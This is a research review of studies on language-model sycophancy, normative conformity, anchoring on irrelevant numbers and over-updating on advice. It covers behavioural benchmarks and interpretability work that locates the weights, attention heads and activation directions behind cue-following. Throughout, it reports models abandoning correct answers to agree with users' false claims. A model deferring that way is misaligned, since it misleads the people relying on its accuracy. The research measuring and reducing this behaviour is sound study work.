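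Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, found social effects on questions with no correct answer. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people follow others who may know better, from normative conformity, in which people follow others to gain acceptance or avoid conflict. Bito and colleagues had six models vote in a meeting on questions such as whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They gave each model a private preference in the prompt and told it that the other people it had asked preferred the alternative.

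Four of the six models voted with the others more often when the ballot was public than when it was anonymous. Five did so more often when the prompt added that the vote would affect how others evaluated them, and four did when it added that the group would keep working together. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the public ballot alone but responded strongly to the prospect of evaluation. The other voters' opinions about fruit were the same in each comparison, so their reliability had not changed.

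These results show that social consequences can influence models' choices, but not that models give up answers they would otherwise consider correct, because the prompt supplied the preference and going along with the group did not make their answers less accurate. The models may also have been predicting how a person in that meeting would vote. The evidence is more mixed on tasks with right and wrong answers. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity* reports more conformity in its informational setting than in its normative one.

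*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) examined cases in which private and public information conflicted but were equally strong. A rational listener would be indifferent, while one under group pressure should favor the public information. Models favored their private information in the medical and investment tasks, but the public information in the legal task, which was the most uncertain of the three. The paper treats this as preliminary evidence that something like normative conformity appears when uncertainty is high.

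### An answer that only a grader will see

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models agree in order to please a user who is watching. They compared answers that the user would see with answers that only an independent grader would see. In both cases, they told the model that the score depended only on factual correctness.

The user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount in both audience conditions. To check that the models had not ignored the description of the audience, the researchers asked them who would receive the answer and what determined the score. They also added a second decision to some prompts. In one version, the model could choose an option worth 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, or a safe option worth 0.4 points either way. In other versions, the safe option was always better, to detect models that chose the risky option whenever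 the user would receive the response. The researchers report that the models understood the audience condition and used it when it affected the right choice.

The test makes it unlikely that models seek approval by working out whether the user will see their answer and agreeing only if so. It also shows that deference persists when the prompt offers no reward for it. Only accuracy counted in both conditions, so a model that agreed only when rewarded for agreeing should have ignored the user's belief in both.

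A habit of agreeing with users, learned in training, could produce the same result, because it would persist even when there is no one to please.

The test also did not vary what was at stake for the model. In the voting experiments, GPT-5.1 responded to being evaluated by the group but hardly to being observed by it. The private-grader test changed who observed the answer but ruled out evaluation by the user in both conditions. A stronger test of approval-seeking would use the same factual questions and make the score depend on the user's rating in one condition and on accuracy in the other. The models might not have treated the prompt's description of the audience as true, even if they could repeat it correctly. They also answered with a single letter, so the test could not detect the tact or evasion that a visible user might encourage in a longer reply.

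### Models that resist users often resist experts too

Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also adopted a credible source's position only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5. On half of the questions Shapira and colleagues used for this comparison, the model had answered wrongly and the user or source endorsed the correct answer, so agreeing would help.

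Neither model was very selective. A model that accepted every correct claim from a credible source and rejected every wrong one would have averaged 50 percent. Opus 5 averaged 27 percent, so it accepted at most 54 percent of the correct claims, and fewer if it accepted any wrong ones. Sonnet 5 averaged 98 percent, so it accepted at least 96 percent of the wrong claims.

Differences in confidence could produce such a link across models, since a model that is surer of its answers is harder for anyone to persuade. Shapira and colleagues therefore compared each model with itself, with and without measures meant to reduce sycophancy. For the frontier models, these were system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user and did not mention other sources. With these prompts, the models adopted both the user's and the other sources' positions less often, and the correlation between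 the two drops was 0.87. The correlation was 0.90 for the open-weight models, where the researchers also adjusted the network's internal activity.

A single tendency to update behind both behaviors would produce this link. But the prompts may have made the models more cautious about all claims, which could weaken two separate tendencies at once. The models in Kumar and Chopra's experiment also do not all fit the pattern. Gemini-3.1-Pro resisted both the user and the source. Grok-4.20 rarely changed its answer for a user who claimed expertise but followed the verified source to a wrong answer in most cases, so resistance to users does not always come with resistance to sources. Grok-4.20 was not selective about evidence either, since it gave up correct answers because a prompt called the wrong ones verified.

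## How much further models move than the evidence warrants

A model that moves toward a speaker's claim makes a mistake only if it moves further than the claim's reliability warrants. To measure the excess, researchers must estimate how far the model should have moved, and every such estimate depends on assumptions about the speaker.

### The user compared with a third party

Atwell and colleagues tested sycophancy on uncertain questions, such as how an unfinished negotiation will end or whether an action is morally acceptable. The prompt in their abstract condition contains some evidence but no opinion. The third-party condition adds that someone with a common first name believes in an outcome, and the user condition attributes that belief to the user instead ("I believe"). They count only the user's extra influence, beyond the third party's, as sycophancy.

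The researchers measure each shift in log-odds. The shift from the abstract condition to the third-party condition is the model's response to an opinion in general, and that response may be reasonable.

| Model | Shift toward a third party's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
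| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A shift of 0.62 raises a probability of 50 percent to 65 percent, and a shift of 0.08 raises it to 52 percent. The two small Llama models barely moved toward the third party's opinion but did move toward the user's, while about four-fifths of GPT-4o mini's shift occurred regardless of whose opinion it was. How much of a shift is specific to the user depends partly on how the researchers asked. When they sampled five estimates per question, Llama 3.2 1B moved by 0.17 for the third party and only 0.35 more for the user.

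This comparison assumes that the user and the third party are equally reliable, which is plausible when the prompt describes neither. The comparison also doesn't show whether the model gives the third party the right weight. If GPT-4o mini's shift of 0.32 is too large, the model defers too much to both, and measuring only the user's extra influence misses most of the problem.

### The model compared with its own probabilities

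A second measure in the same study, Bayesian error, checks whether a model's probabilities fit together. The model states how probable the outcome is before the evidence, and how probable the evidence would be with and without the outcome. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should reach, and the error is the typical distance between that figure and the one it states. (The researchers square the distances, average them and take the square root.)

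Suppose a model gives a deal a probability of 50 percent and rates a friendly remark as twice as likely if a deal is coming than if not. The remark should raise its estimate to 67 percent. If the estimate rises to 80 percent, the model has over-updated, and a user who expects a deal may push it to 85 percent, increasing the error from 13 to 18 points. If the estimate rises only to 55 percent, the same user may push it to 62 percent, reducing the error from 12 to 5 points. Atwell and colleagues found that where models had over-updated and then moved toward the user, the error rose by between 0.03 and 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and where they had under-updated, it fell by between 0.09 and 0.36. Over all cases, the change was small, from −0.03 to +0.06.

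A lower error therefore doesn't show that the model weighed the user's opinion well, since the opinion happened to push the model in the direction where it had fallen short. A higher error doesn't quite establish excessive deference either. The calculation includes the evidence but not the opinion, so it compares the model with a listener who gives the user no weight, although the researchers accept elsewhere that an opinion is evidence.

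### Advice with a stated accuracy

If researchers tell a model how accurate a speaker is, they can include the speaker's opinion when calculating how far the model should move. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then told it what another language model had answered and how often that model was right, from 50 percent, which they described as chance, to 100 percent. They had invented the other model so that they could choose its answers. They measured Gemma's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the two options and used Bayes' rule to calculate how far it should have moved. In the main comparison, they hid Gemma's first answer from it.

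Advice against the first answer moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, across all the stated accuracies. Advice that agreed with the first answer moved it only 1.095 times as far as it should have. The ratios were 3.40 and 1.26 for the larger Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o.

Gemma also gave up its answers more readily than the evidence warranted. If an adviser who is right 60 percent of the time disagrees with her, a Bayesian listener keeps any answer she holds with more than 60 percent confidence. Gemma still changed its answer half the time when it was 92 percent confident. When the adviser was right 70 percent of the time, Gemma changed its answer half the time at 96 percent confidence.

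When the adviser was no better than chance, Gemma changed its answer 77 percent of the time. That adviser is the closest equivalent here to the slot machine, since its answer is no evidence at all. Gemma would have made some of these changes anyway, because it answered afresh without seeing its first choice. But without advice, its average confidence was almost exactly what it should have been, so being asked twice was not enough to make it underconfident.

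Simple deference does not easily explain the asymmetry. A model that merely overrated its adviser would move too far after both agreement and disagreement. Some asymmetry would remain, because a model that starts at 75 percent confidence has more room to fall than to rise. If the adviser is right 70 percent of the time but the model treats it as right 90 percent of the time, the model will move 2.7 times as far as it should after disagreement and 1.7 times as far as it should after agreement. The limited room to rise therefore explains part of the gap, but a ratio near 1.1 for agreement is hard to reconcile with overrating the adviser that much.

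Approval-seeking doesn't explain the pattern well either. The advice came from another model, not the user, and Kumaran and colleagues point out that sycophancy should exaggerate the effect of agreement as well as disagreement. They propose that models are too sensitive to contradiction in general. They also suggest that training on human feedback may have made models too deferential, which researchers could test on models without that training.

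Gemma could also be too stubborn. It changed its answer after opposing advice 39 percent of the time when it could see its first answer, compared with 85 percent when that answer was hidden, even though seeing the answer gave it no new information about the city. This difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to a different model, so Gemma was apparently favoring its own answer rather than anchoring on whatever answer it saw. The difference was much smaller for GPT-4o, which changed its answer 84 percent of the time with its first answer visible and 88 percent with it hidden. A single number for a model's deference would hide the fact that Gemma was both stubborn and oversensitive.

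### A client's answer about risk

Users also tell models about themselves, and a person's account of her own attitudes can be unreliable even if she is honest and knows herself better than anyone else does. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked people in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers ranging from no risk to substantial risk. Between the two surveys, 41 percent of respondents changed their answer, and the correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.47.

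The researchers gave seven models the financial profiles of 800 of these households and asked what share of its financial assets each household should hold in stocks. They changed only the answer about risk. A one-level change moved the recommended share by 19.5 to 28.5 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Among households whose answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

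To judge whether this is too much, Bakshi and colleagues treat each answer as a true attitude plus random error. Their best estimate of the attitude is

estimated level = level predicted from the profile + λ × (stated level − predicted level),

which has the same form as the Bayesian listener's estimate of a lion's pregnancy, with λ as the weight of advice. If all the change between the two surveys is random error, 47 percent of the variation in answers reflects real attitudes. The client's age, wealth and other facts predict 21 percent of the variation. That leaves 79 percent unexplained by the profile, of which 26 percentage points are real attitude, so λ is 26/79, or 0.33. A client whose profile suggests level 2 but who answers 3 should count as 2.33. Advice should then move a third as far as it would if her answer were perfectly reliable.

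The researchers estimated how each model would respond to a reliable answer by adding a note that people almost always repeat their answers to this question. The note made almost no difference for five of the seven models, which responded at least 96 percent as strongly without it. Without the note, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded 89 percent as strongly and Claude Sonnet 5.5 responded 77 percent as strongly. The advice therefore moved farther than the benchmark, from 2.4 times as far for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 3.3 times as far for Mistral Large 4.

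These ratios depend on the assumption that the note reveals how a model would respond to the client's true attitude. A model that ignored the note and kept discounting the answer would look worse than it is. The benchmark is also valid only if errors in the answer are unrelated to the client's attitude or circumstances and advice changes in proportion to the answer. It counts every change of answer as error, although the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys and some people presumably became more cautious. If the answer's reliability were 0.68 instead of 0.47, the models would move 1.4 to 1.8 times as far as the evidence warrants. At 0.8, which is higher than in any repeat test of a single such question that the researchers know of, six models would still move 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as warranted, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be close to the benchmark.

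This result concerns attributed reliability, the quantity that would link factual sycophancy and anchoring on an irrelevant number, although following a client's stated preference is neither. By default, most of these models treated a noisy answer almost as if it were exact. When told in the prompt that about 4 in 10 people choose a different answer two years later, four models reduced their response to between 37 and 46 percent of its original strength, close to the benchmark's recommended 33 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol reduced its response only to 91 percent.

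Even the models that discounted the answer departed from Bayesian updating, because they moved clients toward a standard middling portfolio instead of toward what each client's circumstances suggested. Clients who had refused all risk were advised to hold 22 percent in stocks on average, up from 4 percent. Asking the client worked better. In a scripted test, changing the answer by one level moved the advice by 33.5 points. After one clarifying question, the advice moved by only 1.9 points if the client said the new answer was a mistake, but it still responded fully if she said the change was deliberate. A general discount can't distinguish these cases, so it also weakens the response to clients who really have changed their minds.

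### Conversation and instructions

A model should probably move very little on well-known public claims, because it has usually read more about them than the user has, and a user's confident tone adds little evidence. The Pander Score, the slope of a model's expressed belief on the user's, therefore comes close to measuring excess movement. Botas and colleagues chose claims about subjects such as history, nutrition, politics and the paranormal, on which users were unlikely to have new evidence. Some of the flagship models scored as follows.

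| Model | Score in conversation | Score when the user assigns a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

The Bayesian formula for opinions can convert these slopes into an implied accuracy for the user. In conversation, when a user sounds 90 percent sure, GLM-5.2 moves about as far as it should for a speaker who is right 65 percent of the time. When the user assigns a task, that implied accuracy rises to 82 percent. For Claude Fable 5, it rises from about 50 to 60 percent. The user is no better informed when assigning a task, so these increases suggest compliance more than inference.

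A model that writes a leaflet for a user may, like a speechwriter, adopt the user's premise without treating it as more probable. The judges in this study infer the model's belief from the text it produces, so they can't tell whether the model changed its estimate or only wrote on the user's behalf. Botas and colleagues don't count all such compliance as a fault, and they left harmless requests, such as one for talking points for a debate on school uniforms, out of the score. In a harmful example, a doctor wrongly assumes that a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and asks for a report recommending discharge.

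Models can complete a task without accepting its premise. One prompt asked for a sign that included an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one. Claude Fable 5 still averaged 19 on tasks, though it hardly deferred in conversation. If both scores depended only on how reliable the model took the user to be, a model that gave the user no weight in conversation should have given the user none on tasks. The size of the difference is less certain than its direction, because one of the two judging models produced task scores 6 to 34 points higher than the other.

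### Do models that anchor more also defer more?

If the same inference produced both effects, models that overestimate speakers' reliability should tend to score high on both numerical anchoring and factual sycophancy. No published benchmark appears to measure both in the same models, so the correlation is unknown.

Several studies come close to comparing anchoring with sycophancy, but none measures the two separately. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) scores models on anchoring and seven other cognitive biases, but not on sycophancy. Avena and colleagues combined users' wrong opinions with problems that invite a biased answer, so their results show a joint effect, not two scores that could be correlated. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested three models on four families of bias. One family includes anchoring, neglect of base rates and other errors of judgment. Another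 covers biases that supposedly come from training on human feedback, but it measures how often a model picks the first option in a list, not how often it agrees with a user. Prompts meant to reduce bias made models' choices much less dependent on the order of the options but made the errors of judgment slightly worse, which is a reason to doubt that one remedy works for all biases.

Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, measured nine biases in eight models, including anchoring and the bandwagon effect (the tendency to follow a majority). Before the test question, the model received no message, a neutral message from the user, or a message in which the user showed one of the nine biases. Anchoring hardly changed across these conditions. The bandwagon effect was among the biases that fell most when a biased message replaced the neutral one. The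 models also did not adopt the particular bias that the user showed.

The different responses suggest that anchoring depends less on the conversation than following a majority does. They are only indirect evidence about sycophancy, because the majority was not the user and the user's message did not endorse an answer to the test question.

Results from separate experiments hint at what a proper comparison might find. GPT-5.4 largely adopted the user's count of grammatical errors in Yang's experiment but resisted the self-described expert in Kumar and Chopra's trivia test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted the user in both. GPT-5.4's results suggest that following numbers and following opinions are separate tendencies. But if it took the count as an instruction, the results could be another case of a model complying with a task while resisting a claim.

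A benchmark with both measures would also need many models, because with only eight, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Even a strong correlation could come from general ability rather than a shared tendency to defer, since *The Bias is in the Details* found that larger models were generally less susceptible to the biases it tested. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare models on questions that each answers with similar confidence.

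## Whether the same parts of the network carry both effects

Anchoring and factual sycophancy could respond to the same changes in a prompt and still depend on different parts of the network. Testing this requires access to a model's internals, so the experiments use open-weight models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These are far smaller than flagship models, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

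### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

A network's weights are the learned numbers by which it multiplies the signals that pass through it, and setting a weight to zero removes its contribution. Shapira and colleagues looked for weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that support factual sycophancy but do little else. For each model they collected 512 examples in which it gave up a correct answer after the user suggested a wrong one or doubted the right one. They then estimated how removing each weight w would change the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the sycophantic answer:

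change in loss ≈ −w × (slope of the loss with respect to w).

If w is 0.2 and the slope is −0.05, removing the weight adds about 0.01 to the loss and makes the sycophantic answer about 1 percent less likely.

The researchers made a similar estimate for neutral questions and ordinary instructions, and kept the weights that mattered most for those. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights, about one in ten million, to zero. The estimate treats each weight separately and so misses interactions between weights, but they measured the results with all 1,000 set to zero at once.

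The flip rate, the share of correct answers that changed under the user's influence, fell from 57.4 to 37.5 percent in Llama and from 51.3 to 29.4 percent in Qwen. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network changed these figures by at most half a percentage point. The flip rate also fell for kinds of influence that were absent from the 512 examples. When the user argued for a wrong answer, Llama's flip rate fell from 89.7 to 55.4 percent, a much larger drop than the system prompt against agreeableness had produced.

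Shapira and colleagues then tested the same pruned models on claims from experts, textbooks, tools and other sources labeled reliable in the prompt. The examples used to choose which weights to remove contained no such claims. The table shows how much removing those weights reduced the models' shifts in log-odds.

| Claim | Llama, from the user | Llama, from a reliable source | Qwen, from the user | Qwen, from a reliable source |
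|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts a wrong answer | 35% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| Asserts the right answer | 50% | 53% | 30% | 25% |
| Doubts the right answer | 11% | 13% | 39% | 41% |
| Doubts a wrong answer | 17% | 15% | 35% | 34% |

Removing these weights reduced the influence of the user and the reliable source by similar amounts, so the weights are not specific to deference to users. The removal also did not make the models more selective. In Llama, a right answer from a reliable source lost 53 percent of its influence, while a wrong answer from the user lost only 35 percent.

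General damage is an unlikely explanation, because the pruned models lost less than 4 percentage points on each of twelve tests of reading, knowledge, programming and other abilities. In two of these tests, the models sorted reviews and news articles using made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar", whose meanings they could learn only from examples in the prompt. Llama's accuracy hardly changed on these two tests and Qwen's rose slightly, so the models could still use new information in a prompt.

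The doubts help to show whether the weights merely copy whatever option the prompt mentions. A user who says "I don't think B is correct" mentions B while arguing against it, so copying would move the model toward B. In Qwen, removing the weights reduced the response to doubts about as much as the response to assertions, so the weights do more than copy. In Llama, removing them mainly reduced the response to assertions, so copying could explain more of the effect.

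Shapira and colleagues also repeated the weight selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 39 percent in Llama and 30 percent in Qwen were also in the set chosen for sycophancy. When they repeated the sycophancy selection with fresh examples, 85 percent of the weights in Llama and 70 percent in Qwen were the same. A selection based on trivia questions without claims shared only about 1 percent of its weights with the sycophancy set. Following a user and following a reliable source therefore depend on some of the same weights, but the overlap is less than half of that between two selections for the same behavior. The trivia questions had no answer options, so some of the shared weights may help the model choose among options in general.

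Removing the weights had no consistent effect on flattery. A score for overly positive feedback on users' work went from 49.4 to 49.9 in Llama and from 42.2 to 47.9 in Qwen, and removing random weights produced changes of similar size. Measures of social validation in personal advice fell by about one point. In these two models, giving in to a user's false claim seems more closely related to accepting what a textbook says than to praising a user's poor work.

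### Heads that several cues share

Attention heads, which carry information between words, are much larger units than single weights. Researchers can find the heads that affect an answer by activation patching. Suppose a model answers A to a plain question and B when the user adds "I think the answer is B". The researchers run the second prompt again, but replace one head's output at the answer position with its output from the plain prompt. If the model goes back to A, that head was carrying some of the influence of the user's suggestion.

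Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, did this with four kinds of cue that point to a wrong option:

- a suggestion from the user
- a fabricated earlier answer attributed to the model
- an irrelevant fact about the option
- an earlier example in which the same question has a wrong label

They ranked heads by how many flips each reversed alone, then patched the best eight together. These eight reversed 92 percent of flips in Llama-3.1-8B, 85 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69 percent in Gemma-2-9B, pooled over the four cues. Random sets of eight reversed at most 8 percent. Patching just eight of Llama's 1,024 heads can therefore undo most of the cues' effect. In the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, the influence is more spread out, and the best eight heads reversed only 44 percent of flips.

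Eight heads could serve four cues with two separate heads for each, so Gupta and colleagues chose heads using three of the cues and tested them on the fourth. The heads still reversed 81 to 98 percent of the flips in Llama and 60 to 75 percent in Gemma-2-9B, so the cues mostly share the same heads. The researchers also note that consistency training, which teaches a model to answer as if a cue were absent, partly protects against cues left out of the training, as we would expect if the cues share a circuit.

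Only one of the four cues is an opinion from the user. The irrelevant fact about an option is more like a number from a slot machine, because it brings an answer to mind without anyone endorsing it. If the same attention heads carry both that fact and the user's opinion, they look more like a general route from the prompt to the answer than a mechanism for making inferences about speakers, although a Bayesian listener might still take the fact as a hint.

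Gemma-2-2b, the smallest model in the circuit experiments, gave little weight to what users said about their own reliability. One cue began "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong" and then named an option. The model chose that option on 71 percent of questions, compared with 84 percent after a plain "I think the answer is" and 14 percent without a cue. Gupta and colleagues then multiplied the attention weights on the plain cue by 0.1 in every layer. This removed 75 percent of the wrong answers the cue had added, but also 76 percent of the accuracy gained when the cue named the right option. Reducing attention to the cue therefore reduces deference to right and wrong claims about equally.

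How the cue reaches the effective heads is less clear. Gupta and colleagues call a head a "reader" if it usually attends most to the letter of the suggested option, and a "writer" if it usually attends elsewhere but patching it reverses many flips. They list nine readers in the three models where eight heads worked well, but only one was among the eight most effective heads. They tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2b. Patching three early readers reversed 17 of 76 flips, but only 1 when the researchers held the writers' outputs fixed. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 flips, and 3 with the writers' outputs fixed. The writers thus pass on influence from many heads, as a general final stage would.

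In four of five models, the circuit also depends little on any single head. Disabling the most important one reduced cue-following by at most one percentage point more than disabling a random head. Other research supports the heads' location, since the strongest ones in Llama and OLMo occupy the same positions as heads that a separate group had linked to persuasion. The circuit already exists in base models.

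### Separate directions and shared heads

A network also holds a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer while it processes a prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 of them per layer at every position in the text. If they change in a consistent way when the model follows a cue, that change is a direction in the space of possible activations. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, extracted a direction for each of seven kinds of cue in five model families. They took the activations at the position where the answer begins and calculated

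direction = average when the model gave in − average when it resisted,

scaled to a length of 1.

To test whether a direction affects behavior, they used steering, which here meant subtracting a multiple of the direction from the activations while the model was answering. At strengths that preserved at least 90 percent of correct answers, this restored 7 to 20 percent of the flipped answers, compared with less than 5 percent for a random direction. The directions therefore causally affect the behavior, but less strongly than the eight heads do.

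The cosine between two directions measures their similarity. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The user's suggestion and the fabricated earlier answer both put a wrong answer into the conversation, but the cosine between their directions was only 0.40 in Gemma, 0.34 in Qwen, 0.33 in OLMo and 0.12 in Mistral. In Llama it was −0.25, an angle of about 104 degrees, slightly past perpendicular. How much the cues overlap depends on the model. Four of them, including the user's suggestion and the irrelevant fact, had directions with cosines of 0.72 to 0.85 in Qwen but hardly overlapped in Llama.

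This does not necessarily contradict the finding of shared heads, even though both studies used the same benchmark and several of the same models. A head responds to weighted sums of the activations that reach it, so different changes in the activations can affect it in the same way. For example, suppose a network has only two activations and a head that responds to their sum. The user's suggestion raises the first activation by 1, while the fabricated answer lowers the first by 0.25 and raises the second by 0.97. The cosine between these two changes is −0.25, but both raise the sum, by 1 and 0.72 respectively.

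Steering one cue with another cue's direction gives some evidence that real networks work this way. In Llama, a cue's own direction restored an average of 29.2 percent of flipped answers, compared with 21.9 percent for another cue's direction and 0.8 percent for a random direction. In Qwen, the figures were 18.5, 13.3 and 4.4 percent. These tests used the steering strengths that restored the most answers, with no limit on the harm to correct ones. In Llama, directions that barely resemble each other have much the same effect, which makes sense if they feed into the same heads. *Many Biases, One Circuit* cites a similar result from Jain, Yost and Abdullah, who found modes of sycophancy that have distinct representations but share most of their attention heads.

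The cues' effects are still partly distinct. When Gupta and colleagues built a single direction for a given cue from all the others, it worked less well than the cue's own direction in every case they tested. But some of this difference may come from the method. Patching compares the same question with and without a cue, whereas the directions were built by comparing questions on which the model gave in with other questions on which it resisted, so they may partly reflect how hard the questions were.

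A pattern in activations can also cover only some of the situations in which a behavior occurs. Shapira and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize sycophantic answers from activations. It was more than 99 percent accurate when they reworded the user's suggestion, but only about 51 percent accurate, about chance, when the user pushed back after the model had answered. The classifier still tended to score sycophantic answers higher there, but its cutoff no longer separated them from other answers. Removing weights reduced sycophancy in both situations.

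A direct test would combine steering with patching. Researchers could subtract a cue's direction while holding the outputs of the eight shared heads at their values when the cue is present. If the direction works through those heads, subtracting it should have little effect.

### How a slot machine's number reaches the answer

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced the effect of irrelevant numbers through four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They turned 100 anchoring questions into multiple-choice questions, each with nine numerical options. For one question, the right answer was 27 days, and the options included a low anchor of 15 and a high anchor of 49. The prompt began by describing a slot machine that had stopped on one of the anchors. A control prompt replaced that number with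 a string of Xs.

A language model gives each option a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Owusu and colleagues measured the difference

m = logit of the right option − logit of the anchor's option,

which equals the log-odds of the right option against the anchor's. In the instruction-tuned Llama, high anchors lowered m by 1.41 on average, so the odds of the right answer against the anchor fell by a factor of about 4. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, m fell by 7.10, a factor of about 1,200. Even then, Qwen's average answer moved only about a fifth of the way across the range of options, presumably because the anchor's option had been extremely improbable at first.

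The measure m leaves out the other seven options. If a model's preferred answer moves from 27 to 35 days, the model has been anchored, but m may not reflect the full change. The correlation between the fall in m and the movement of the average answer ranged from 0.75 for high anchors in the base Llama to 0.18 for high anchors in the instruction-tuned Llama. The pathways found in the instruction-tuned model may therefore be weak evidence of how its estimates move.

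To find the pathways, the researchers treated the network as a set of components, such as attention heads, and the connections between them. They scored each connection by how much the anchor changed it and how strongly such a change would affect m. Then they ran the control prompt, kept the highest-scoring connections as they were, and replaced everything else with values from the anchored prompt. The share of the anchor's effect that the selected connections account for is

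(m with the selected connections − m with the anchor) / (m in the control − m with the anchor).

If m is 5 in the control, 3 with the anchor and 4.8 with the selected connections, those connections account for 90 percent of the effect.

The best scoring method achieved 92 to 97 percent, averaged over selections ranging from none of the connections to all of them. Methods that selected whole components achieved 36 to 71 percent. A component can take part in many tasks, so it makes sense that individual connections would isolate anchoring better. The most important connections mostly linked attention heads to each other, but many involved multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the network's other main type of component, which transform the information at a single position.

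Low and high anchors act through almost the same pathways. The two sets of scores had nearly identical distributions across the layers, with correlations above 0.99. Of the top 5 percent of connections for one anchor, 66 to 71 percent were also in the top 5 percent for the other. Connections chosen with low anchors worked almost as well for high anchors, and vice versa. This is evidence against separate mechanisms for raising and lowering an estimate. It is consistent with a mechanism that favors whichever option matches the number in the prompt, but also with a model that uses the number as a hint about the answer.

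Instruction tuning changes which connections matter most, but not the layers where they are concentrated. The base and tuned versions of a model shared 64 to 66 percent of their top connections, only slightly less than the overlap between low and high anchors. Still, a small set of connections chosen in one version often failed to transfer to the other. For low anchors in the base version of Qwen, the top 5 percent of connections chosen in that version accounted for 92 percent of the anchor's effect, while those chosen in the tuned version accounted for 29 percent. Transfer was better for high anchors.

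Two circuits can therefore share about two-thirds of their connections and still not be interchangeable. Likewise, the one-third overlap between the weights for following users and the weights for following reliable sources does not by itself show a shared mechanism. Removing the weights for following users weakened the influence of sources, which is stronger evidence for one.

Studies differ on how early in the network anchoring occurs. Huang and colleagues, who built the dataset of fjord and pelican questions, used activation patching and found that anchoring acts mainly in the early layers. Owusu and colleagues found that the important connections start mostly in the first half of the network in Llama, but in the middle and later layers in Qwen. *CogBias* found that steering worked best in early layers for reducing errors of judgment, and in middle layers for reducing the preference for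 the first option on a list. It pools anchoring with other errors of judgment, so this result does not show where anchoring occurs.

### Whether the cue heads also carry numbers

Neither *Many Biases, One Circuit* nor *Localizing Anchoring Pathways* reports patching the cue heads on prompts with a numerical anchor. Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so the test would not require new models. Researchers could replace the outputs of the eight heads that carry a user's wrong suggestion on the slot-machine prompt with their outputs on the control prompt, and measure how much of m recovers. They could also run the slot-machine questions on the models from which Shapira and colleagues removed 1,000 weights.

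The locations of the two circuits don't predict whether the same parts carry both effects. In Llama, the reader and writer heads that Gupta and colleagues name are in layers 15 to 20 of 32, while the connections that carry anchoring start mostly in earlier layers. In Qwen2.5-7B both are in later layers, with the heads in layers 21 to 26 of 28. But a connection that starts in an early layer can end at a later head, so these heads could receive the anchor's influence even in Llama. Gupta and colleagues also searched only a band of layers around the middle of each network, so they could not have found important heads near the start.

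The circuits probably differ somewhat, because the tasks differ. A user who writes "I think the answer is B" gives the model an option's letter, but when the anchor is a number, such as a slot machine's 49, the model has to match it to an option before the anchor can favor that option's letter. The two effects could use separate parts of the network until then and share only the last step, in which the model favors a letter.

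That last step may also exaggerate how much the cues have in common. In a multiple-choice test, an opinion, an irrelevant fact and a sound argument can each change a model's answer only by changing the letter it gives. Some heads specialize in selecting that letter. Patching such a head with its output from the plain prompt reinserts a signal for the original answer, which could reverse the flip whatever caused it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their heads may overlap with these answer-selection heads. Patching the same heads after good evidence has changed the model's answer would help to show whether they merely select letters, because patching letter-selecting heads should reverse that change too.

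Tests in which the model doesn't answer with a letter suggest that letters explain much of the overlap between the two effects, but not all of it. In Gemma-2-2b, patching the circuit's heads reversed 80 percent of the flips that a user's suggestion caused in multiple-choice questions. On trivia questions without options, it reversed 15.6 percent, compared with 1.3 to 7.1 percent for random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the circuit reversed 4 of 56 flips on trivia questions, one more than the best random set, although patching the writer heads alone reversed 10. When the questions had options but the cue and the answer used the option's text instead of its letter, patching the circuit reversed 20 percent of flips in Gemma-2-2b and 15 percent in Llama, compared with less than 4 percent for random heads.

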